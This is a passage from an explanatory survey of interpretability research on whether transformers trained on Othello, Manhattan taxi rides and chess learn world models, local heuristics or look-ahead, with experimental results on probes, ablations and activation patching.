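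Other neurons do follow rough rules. Some respond mainly to the number of moves played. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and suggest they help because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and more often legal later. The logit lens also showed higher scores for illegal squares next to a disc than for other illegal squares. A legal move requires an occupied neighbouring square, but not every square with an occupied neighbour is legal, so the network may use this rule as a first approximation. The scores of legal moves rose gradually from layer to layer, with no sharp boundary between computing the board and choosing moves.

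### Switching off the neurons

A neuron can detect a pattern almost perfectly and still have little influence on the network's output. To measure this influence, Lin and colleagues ablated each pattern neuron in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average, and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03 per cent. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15 per cent on average, so the pattern neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect this helps the network give all legal moves equal probability.

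The direction of the effect in layers 3 to 6 supports their account, but its size does not show how much these neurons matter. Several neurons may detect the same pattern, or the network may rely mostly on something else.

Singh and colleagues tested this by ablating whole groups of neurons. They first fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as "is D1 yours?" In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. For each playable square, they then chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that respond to the first. If the trees are right, this should hurt the move when the first pattern makes it legal, and much less when only the second pattern (the control) does. These are the results for the 48 squares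 outside the central four-by-four block:

| Effect on the legal move | First pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below a tenth of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below a hundredth of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

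The neurons clearly compute part of what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the network's accuracy on legal moves fell only from 99.995 to 99.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues take this incomplete effect as a sign that other mechanisms also contribute. The effect was less selective on the 12 squares around the centre, where the neurons' functions seem to overlap more.

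In a broader test, they replaced all the well-described neurons in several layers with their decision trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that short rules capture most of what those neurons contribute. The test does not explain the neurons in the other half of layer 5, and the study is not fully independent of the first, since Karvonen and Rager worked on both.

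Rules for flipping discs did worse in a test in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis. Some neurons had appeared to flip particular lines of discs. For example, L1N1411 seemed to respond to a move on H7, G6 or F5 that flips the discs on the diagonal as far as C2. Maar matched neurons to rules of this kind and, for each move, ablated every neuron that did not match a rule that applied. The remaining neurons should still have flipped the right discs, but they did no better than a network with all of these neurons ablated, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that many stayed on.

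Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and warns that the test covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The test was also strict, because it required a few labelled neurons to be sufficient by themselves. If many neurons each contribute a little to every flip, the test would fail even though the network is a bag of heuristics. So the result is evidence against each rule having its own neuron, but much weaker evidence against the network being a bag of heuristics.

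### Whether a tidier algorithm would fit

A person following a game keeps one board and updates it after every move, up to 60 times in sequence. A commenter on the 2024 report argued that a transformer cannot work this way. From previous moves, each layer can read only what earlier layers computed. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at the end of layer 5. Layer 6 is the first that can use it at move 21, so the board after move 21 is complete at the end of layer 6 at the earliest, and the board after move 22 at the end of layer 7. The network runs out of layers within a few moves.

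The network therefore has to build each board from earlier boards that are only partly worked out. A component that only decided which discs to flip would need its own past results as input, which this architecture does not allow. The commenter suggested that the partly worked-out information may take the form of "probably true based on heuristics". A more general rule might not save much work, because the network would still have to apply it separately at every square. Another commenter thought it plausible that Othello-GPT is already close to the best its architecture allows.

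This makes messy rules weaker evidence that the network failed to learn. The network may use many local rules because a short sequential procedure does not fit into eight layers, and a list of rules may itself have a short description. But the argument does not rule out a tidier method. The first commenter had not thought about alternatives for long, and mentioned one, computing one part of the board before another, but judged it wasteful.

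Maar's work on the attention heads shows how the network might use unfinished boards. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, with weights that hardly change from game to game. They appear to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. The result resembles a weighted average of earlier guesses, which can correct a mistake in the latest one. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on the colour of 81.8 per cent of occupied squares, and on up to 97 per cent for some combinations of layer, move and square. Agreement varied between squares on the rim of the board and those inside it, and different heads copy colours for different regions, so this mechanism also depends partly on a square's position.

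The network also depends on information it computes at earlier moves for use at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes Othello models trained in a way that keeps them from learning to compute information for later use. Their training was less stable, they predicted moves less accurately, and probes recovered much less of the board from them.

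Othello-GPT's mistakes fit this account too. Its top choice was legal in 99.94 per cent of the positions in *How High Is 0.6?*, but in only 98.67 per cent of those that followed a pass. The move list does not mark passes, so the network has to infer that a player had no legal move. It computes which moves are legal only in its last layers, probably too late for the early layers to use the result at the next move. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. Longer games need more updates, though crowded boards may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

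### How much of the board the network has learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on Othello would rely on the board when it learned a new task. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict moves, then gave it a small extra task in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1. After further training on 100 examples, they recorded the labels it gave to other move lists, and they repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, while lists that lead to different boards should often get different labels. That gives two scores:

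- same-board score = how often the labels agree when the boards are the same
- different-board score = 1 − how often the labels agree when the boards differ

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624. A transformer with no Othello training, given the same small tasks, scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had improved neither score.

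Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal moves. The different-board score was only 0.458 for boards that had the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 for boards that did not. They also retrained Mamba networks, another type, to output the whole board. The boards these networks produced often had some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, and they cite the 2024 report to support their view that the networks rely on heuristics.

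Other results in the same paper complicate that conclusion. When trained on a larger set of games to tell which colour had more discs, the transformer was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one with no Othello training. In telling whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the scores were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent. The transformer had evidently learned a good deal about who holds which squares from predicting moves. The test with random labels also covered only 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings that lead to the same board. The probes and Vafa's test may both be right if the network computes most of the board but tends to learn new tasks from the features closest to its output, which concern legal moves.

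The choice of training games also matters. Cao and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Vafa and others, in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches a far wider range of positions, so rules that work only in familiar openings help less.

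Othello-GPT has a world model, at least in the version trained on random games, and a bag of heuristics is the best current account of how it computes much of that model. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns what the network represents and the second how it computes it. Neither involves search. Whether a move is legal depends only on the present board, so predicting legal moves does not require looking ahead. The training games also did not favour strong moves over weak ones, so they gave the network no criterion for ranking continuations.

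## Finding a route through Manhattan

Othello-GPT only had to predict which moves were legal. A network that gives directions also has to choose legal moves that lead to a destination, so search could help it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks gave good directions, but the paper concluded that they were far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examined the inside of the best of these networks and found an accurate map.

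### Training on taxi rides

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each with a direction of travel. A ride consists of a token for the origin, a token for the destination, a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and a token that marks the end. The networks never receive coordinates or a picture of the map. Vafa and colleagues made three sets of rides:

- **Shortest paths.** 2.9 million rides follow the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips.
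- **Noisy shortest paths.** 31 million rides follow routes that are shortest after random delays, which imitate traffic, have been added to the streets.
- **Random walks.** 91 million rides start at a random intersection, take a random legal turn at each step and stop after a random number of moves, always fewer than 100. The "destination" is wherever the walk happened to end.

A random walk isn't heading anywhere, but knowing where it ended still helps to predict its next turn. If the taxi is at intersection v and the walk ends at D, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next intersection is v′:

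P(v′ next | at v, ends at D) = P(v′ next | at v) × P(ends at D | v′ next) / P(ends at D | at v)

The first factor is the same for every legal turn, and the denominator doesn't depend on v′. The best prediction therefore gives each legal turn a probability proportional to the chance that a walk through v′ ends at D. That chance is usually higher for turns towards D, so even a network trained on random walks can predict better by learning which direction D is in.

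All three networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for pairs of origin and destination that were absent from their training rides. A route was valid if every move was legal and the ride ended at the destination. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. Each network's most probable move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time.

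### Testing for a map from the outside

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs. Players may use any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Likewise, many intersections in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model that confuses two of them may show no sign of it until several moves later.

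Two better tests use the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Here a state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. A network "accepts" a sequence if it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Since both routes lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after each. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route and check whether the network accepts all of them after the second. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

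The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. The researchers look for continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, cutting each one off at the first move that separates the states. They compare this true list with the network's own list, which consists of the continuations that it accepts after the first route only:

- distinction precision = share of the network's list that really separates the two states
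- distinction recall = share of the true list that the network also accepts after the first route only

| Training rides | Present intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on the last three measures. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. An Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

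The compression test is strict because a pair fails if the network rejects a single move in any of the 30 continuations. If each continuation has 80 moves, the network has to accept all 2,400 moves for the pair to pass. A network that wrongly rejected one move in 1,000 at random would fail about nine in ten pairs. The score also depends on the threshold for accepting a move. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it then accepted almost anything. No threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried gave high scores on all three measures.

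### The reconstructed map and the detours

To show what the networks had learned, Vafa and colleagues drew a map for each one from 6,400 rides it generated. Their program kept the real intersections and followed real streets as long as it could. When a ride included an illegal move, the program added a false street, choosing the one that made the largest number of the following moves legal. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others.

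About a fifth of these rides were invalid, so the false streets might have come from random errors by a network with an accurate map. To test this, the researchers mislabelled random moves in correct rides at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. When 1 per cent of moves were replaced at random, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the shortest-path network and from 96 to 52 per cent for the noisy one. When 10 per cent were replaced, the shares fell to 8 and 3 per cent. The random-walk network still completed 97 per cent of rides with half its moves replaced, and 74 per cent with three quarters replaced.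 In a harsher test, each replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, and the random-walk network completed 51 per cent of rides with three quarters of its moves replaced.

These results show that the random-walk network differs in kind from the other two. It had clearly learned a lot about the streets, but it failed in ways that a driver with a map would not.

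### A map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues looked for this network's map in its residual stream. For each intersection, they averaged the activity when the taxi was there over many rides, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the stream. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90 per cent accurate for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

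The 2024 paper had already used a probe to read the taxi's position accurately, and Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network used that information. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted its direction from the residual stream at layer 11 and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right at the second intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8 per cent of trials when they used random intersections. The result agrees with other evidence that transformers use internal maps, including the study of maze-solving networks in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024).

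The network also represents the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to each intersection's average activity, they recovered exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. They then inserted the direction representing an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,500 candidates, for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested. Linear probes predicted the next intersection correctly in 89.2 per cent of cases at intersections left out of their training. But a probe might get some of these right from the city's layout alone, so the insertion test is better evidence that the network stores the connections between intersections.

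The network tracks the taxi using its recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the information about past positions on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Removing the information about past moves while keeping the positions hardly changed the accuracy. So the network updates a running estimate of the taxi's position instead of retracing the ride from the start.

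Much of this map resembles a lookup table, with an entry for each intersection and its legal moves. The streets of Manhattan follow no short formula, so any accurate map has to list them, and the resemblance doesn't make this map a poor substitute for an algorithm.

### The goal compass

Legal moves alone would leave the taxi wandering. Beckmann and colleagues found a second signal, which they call the goal compass, that represents the direction from the present intersection to the destination. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by this direction and averaged the activity in each group, after allowing for differences between intersections. If μ(b) is the average for group b and θ(b) its angle, the two axes of the compass are

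v(cos) = Σ cos θ(b) × μ(b)

v(sin) = Σ sin θ(b) × μ(b)

Together the two axes form a dial like the ones language models use for numbers. The activity along them gives the position of the hand, with a median error of 18.1 degrees on new rides.

When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass hand to a direction they chose at every move, the taxi went roughly that way, with a median error of 18.1 degrees after at most 12 moves. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random pair of axes had no such effect.

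The two signals add in the logits, much as the arithmetic rules do. An intersection's direction gives legal moves a logit of about +12 and illegal ones about −4. Turning the compass from pointing away from a move to pointing towards it raises that move's logit by about 2, which multiplies its odds by about seven. The compass can therefore determine which legal move wins, but it is far too weak to make an illegal move win. These figures come from different layers and methods, so the sum is only approximate.

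### How overlapping features lead to illegal moves

If the map is accurate and the legal-move signal is so strong, something else must cause the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is that the network sometimes fails to identify the current intersection because the directions that represent different intersections overlap.

The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. It packs the intersections more tightly than it needs to, since 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation between them. Storing more features than there are independent directions is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activity along one direction also registers along others that point a similar way. On average, an intersection's direction is only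 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

Suppose the taxi is at intersection T and the network writes T's direction into the stream with strength s. Let W be another intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The stream also contains noise, which adds e(T) to the reading for T and e(W) to the reading for W:

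reading for T = s + e(T)

reading for W = c × s + e(W)

The network mistakes T for W when the second reading exceeds the first, which happens when

e(W) − e(T) > (1 − c) × s

This takes a lot of noise if the signal is strong. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals to an s of 509. At that level, with c at 0.65, the noise has to favour W by 178. If s falls to 171, a margin of 60 is enough. The typical noise along a single direction was about 56 in the milder mistakes they examined, and thousands of wrong intersections compete at once.

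Most of these mistakes do no harm. The network gives similar directions to intersections that allow the same moves, so a move that is legal at W is usually legal at T. The record of recent positions can then correct the estimate before the taxi goes wrong. But when the signal weakens further, the network can pick an intersection whose direction is less similar to the true one's. In one group of illegal moves, the median strength was 244 and the wrong intersection shared only a third of its legal moves with the true one. In another, the median was 171 and the wrong intersection typically shared none. The legal-move signal still works as usual, but it gives the moves for the wrong intersection, so the taxi tries to take a street that doesn't exist at its true position.

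In 24 per cent of the illegal moves, the true intersection still had the strongest reading, but several wrong ones were active enough to produce the move together. Another 16 per cent came late in long rides, when a separate signal for giving up had become active and the noise was unusually high.

To test the explanation, Beckmann and colleagues weakened the signal and added noise on rides that were going well, and illegal moves appeared. They also removed the noise just before real mistakes, which cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of mistake.

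The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of moments in the training rides fit this description, because a random walk of fewer than 100 moves rarely ends far from where it began. In the rides used to draw the map, origin and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In the map rides, 5.4 per cent of moments fit the description, but 57.4 per cent of the rides that left the real streets did so at one of these moments.

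This may also explain why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the control. If one move in a correct ride is mislabelled, the program usually has to add only a short false street to reach the real next intersection. But a network that has lost track of its position may produce directions that fit a different location, and the program then has to add a long false street to connect the two places.

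### How much the explanation covers

Forced detours lead to the same conditions. A single forced move did not weaken the position signal more than an ordinary move did. But the least likely legal move usually takes the taxi away from its destination, so repeated detours leave the taxi far from it late in the ride, on a route unlike those in training.

The compression test seems to measure something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the network made errors during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, from at most 4 moves away to at least 61, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score for this network is therefore poor evidence that it confuses the two routes where they meet.

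As a final test, they added the correct intersection's direction to the residual stream after every move:

| Measure | Without help | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between distant points with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Giving the network its correct position removed about two thirds of the failures in ordinary long rides but only about a quarter of those under detours, though another way of supplying the position might have removed more. Some of the remaining failures have little to do with an incoherent map. In a larger set of detour rides, 10.7 per cent ended because the network stopped in the wrong place. The experiment suggests that losing track of position is one important cause of failure, but there may be others.

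Two smaller random-walk networks, with 384 numbers in the residual stream instead of 1,600, completed 77.5 and 78.5 per cent of the detour rides. They lost track of their location less often than the large network, although they had less room to store the map. Longer training may be the reason, since they went through the training data six times rather than once.

The study by Beckmann and colleagues is a recent preprint, and nobody, including Vafa's group, seems to have published a reply as of early October 2026. The edits and controls are strong evidence that the large random-walk network contains a usable map. The explanation of the network's failures is newer and more complicated, and other researchers have not yet tested it.

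### The networks trained on shortest paths

The 2024 verdict holds up much better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually redirect the next move | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
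| Next intersection read correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides completed despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both networks have a working representation of direction but show little sign of a usable map. The first row understates how well the shortest-path network represents its position, because that measure depends on averaging the activity at each intersection. A trained probe read the network's position with 92.3 per cent accuracy, close to the figure in the 2024 paper. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to edit the position, only 20.5 per cent of the edits worked, compared with 35.5 per cent when they used the averages. The network encodes its position, but apparently not in a form that the rest of the network uses in the same way as the random-walk network does.

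Yet this same network found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that its training rides already contained most of the answers. Any later part of a shortest path is also a shortest path to the same destination, so a ride of 38 moves, about the average, also shows the best route from each intersection it passes. The 2.9 million rides contain over 100 million such partial routes, with many repeats, while the map has only about 21 million pairs of origin and destination. A network could therefore do well on "new" pairs by recombining familiar stretches of route. It would probably fail after a detour, because a route with a wrong turn is unlike any in its training. Neither paper tested this explanation, and the mechanism these networks use remains unclear.

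The amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because the noisy network processed about 8.4 billion tokens in training, counting repeats, and the random-walk network about 4.7 billion. Variety seems to matter more, as it did with the Othello games.

Changing the training objective has helped only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained the shortest-path network on the same rides, but had it predict up to eight moves at once and keep those predictions consistent with its later internal activity. When 1 per cent of moves were detours, the share of valid rides rose from 69.2 to 73.3 per cent. The compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, but the network still did not have a good map.

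*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a smaller experiment. The researchers trained transformers on four-by-four grids whose squares had new names in every sequence, so each network had to work out the layout afresh. One network, which learned to predict legal steps in random walks, could still complete loops of 4 to 12 moves when the researchers erased its record of past directions from layer 8 onwards. This suggests that it had converted the directions into a position by then. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on that record through all 12 layers. Extra training with random walks as input made one of them more flexible but did not remove this dependence.

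The random-walk network also used a simple heuristic, tending after two or three steps to predict a return to the previous square, which is always legal. Its accuracy was 100 per cent at that point, fell to 71 per cent after about 11 steps, and recovered to more than 96 per cent after 30, when it had seen more of the grid. Comparing it with the other networks doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because it only had to predict legal steps while they had to produce a route. In the Manhattan study, all three networks had the same task.

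### Whether the network searches

The random-walk network reached its destination on 81 per cent of the test rides whose endpoints were a median of 32 moves apart, far beyond the usual distance in training. This doesn't establish that it plans a route, because the legal-move signal and the compass together form a local rule of preferring legal moves that point towards the destination. A similar rule got stuck at a dead end in the six-square maze. But such a rule works at any distance if the streets rarely force a driver to turn away from the goal, as in the grid that covers much of Manhattan.

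Chance also helps a taxi stuck at a dead end. The researchers drew each move at random according to the network's probabilities, so the taxi could eventually wander out. On one set of rides, the taxis' routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length, as one would expect from a network trained on random walks.

Beckmann and colleagues reduced this wandering by editing a single direction in the residual stream. The routes that reached their destination then averaged 1.26 times the shortest length, but the share that did so fell from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent. The network can evidently take much more direct routes than it normally does. In a grid, though, closely following the compass direction to the destination would also produce direct routes, so they are not evidence of search either.

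The best hint of something more is that probes could read which intersection the taxi would have reached by moves it did not take. A searching network would need this kind of information. But the probes looked only one move ahead, and the appendices contain no attempt to read a route of several moves from the network's activity, or to edit one and see whether the taxi follows it. The position edits don't test for such a route because both intersections were one move from the destination. Steering the compass doesn't test for one either, because the researchers reset it at every move.

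So there is evidence that the network has a world model and a sense of direction, but no evidence that it compares several routes. It is goal-directed in the sense that its moves change suitably when the destination changes. It is less clear how the network would respond to new obstacles, because the detours changed the taxi's moves but not the streets.

The network may still be searching, because nobody has tested it on the rides where search would make a difference. One-way streets create such rides, since the quickest route to some destinations in the north starts by going south. A network that relied on compass direction would tend to start north on these rides, while one that compared routes would start south. Beckmann and colleagues did not report results for these rides separately.

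## Looking ahead in chess

A taxi that always heads roughly towards its destination will usually get there. Rules like that are less reliable in chess, where the winning move may look bad at first and pay off only a turn later. Chess is also convenient to study because people have written strong chess programs by hand, so researchers know what look-ahead would involve. Jenner and colleagues looked for it in one of the strongest chess networks.

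### A network that answers in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries out sequences of moves, spends more effort on promising ones, and uses the results to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move in a position. It does this in a single pass through its layers, without trying a move and examining the result.

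The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer and about 109 million weights. Each of the 64 squares is a token with its own residual stream, so researchers can ask what the network stores on a particular square. Unlike the Othello network, Leela receives the complete board as input. To score a move from square a to square b, its output stage uses only the final vectors of those two squares:

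logit(a to b) = source(h(a)) · target(h(b))

Here h is a square's final vector, "source" and "target" are two small learned functions, and the dot means multiplying their outputs entry by entry and adding the products. Information about a future move can therefore affect the choice of the present move only if it reaches one of these two squares.

Leela always receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move. Each square's token also lists the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn this geometry.

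Leela's developers trained this version to imitate the results of an earlier model's tree search, so it learned to produce in one pass answers that the earlier model had reached by examining many positions. A program with a slightly smaller policy network and no search achieved ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

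### The knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as an example throughout their work. White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the file in front of the king, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third. A rule based only on the knight's safety would reject the first move, because a pawn can capture the knight. Following the line to the rook's move shows why the sacrifice works.

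Finding the move doesn't prove that the network calculates this line. A network could learn that a knight check on g6 is strong when the king is on h8, a pawn is on h7 and a rook can reach the h-file. Experienced human players know many such patterns. The pattern would include where pieces could go later, but the network might recognize it without working through the moves.

### Choosing puzzles and altering them

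Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They wanted puzzles that were hard to solve with simple heuristics, so they discarded any puzzle where a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10 per cent probability to any move the solver had to find.

They also required Leela to give at least 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's moves, because if Leela failed a puzzle, they wouldn't know which of many wrong lines to look for. Finally, they required the weaker network to give at least 50 per cent probability to the opponent's reply, so that there was one obvious continuation. These filters left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

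Activation patching required a slightly altered version of each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 per cent but hardly changed the weaker network's probability for that move. It then chose the one that changed the weaker network's overall move probabilities least. The difference between the two positions was therefore important but hard for a weak player to recognize. In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, which lies between h4 and the king.

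### Evidence for look-ahead

The first experiment swapped activity from the altered position into the original one, a single square and layer at a time. Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. For comparison, they took the strongest effect in each puzzle from the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50 per cent down to 37.

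In the knight puzzle, patching had the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones. The early and late effects are expected, because h6 is where the two inputs differ and g6 is where the output stage reads the knight's move. A rule that used only the present board could have carried the information straight from h6 to g6, so the effect at h4 suggests that the network first works out what the change means for the rook's future move.

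Jenner and colleagues then looked for the component that connects the third move to the first. When they patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

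They set this one weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 unchanged. This is a precise intervention, since the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 18. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the head can't be the whole mechanism. Setting all the other weights in the head to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

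Other heads seem to work out the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found what they call piece-movement heads, of which 22 attend mainly to squares a knight's move away, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. When the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked the information that rook heads carried away from h4, except to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move but had more trouble using its effects.

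This test used only puzzles that continued beyond the third move. In 60 per cent of them, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for a different type of piece, or blocking information from a random square, made little difference. The network probably uses these heads for simpler jobs too, such as finding which pieces are under attack now.

The third line of evidence was a probe for the third move's target square. Its design follows the way L12H12 compares two squares:

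P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of [ (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c ]

where t is the first move's target square, h is a square's vector at one layer, and U, V and c are learned. A similar probe then predicts which square the piece came from. After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target square with 92 per cent accuracy on puzzles left out of its training. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

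A probe could still succeed by detecting threats already on the board, such as a rook's ability to reach a square near the king. Jenner acknowledged this weakness in an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3*, on the podcast AXRP. He said that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, and that the interventions were more robust but less obviously about look-ahead.

The experiments make a strong case for look-ahead in many of these puzzles. However, Jenner told Filan that his group had no results showing that adding a direction found by the probe changed the network's move. Removing the probe's direction often hurt performance, but so did other changes of similar size. The network has a representation of future moves, but nobody has rewritten it to produce a different plan. Researchers did rewrite the representation of the taxi's position in Manhattan.

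### The limit to one line

Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. In the interview, Jenner described two algorithms that would fit their results. One starts from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and finds a move to play now that prepares it. The other considers several moves it could play now and evaluates each by its best continuation. Only the second would be search in the sense of comparing candidate lines.

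It is also unclear how the network handles the opponent. Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had little effect, even in puzzles where the first move was to a different square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter. Another possibility is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

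Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to study longer lines and positions with two good moves. According to the abstract, the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting four moves by the solver and three replies. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Probes could read the fifth move's target square, but for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect.

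Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The third move's target square matters most in puzzles like the knight puzzle, where the first two moves land on the same square (g6) and the third lands elsewhere. It matters less when all three moves land on different squares, and least when the third move captures the piece that moved in reply.

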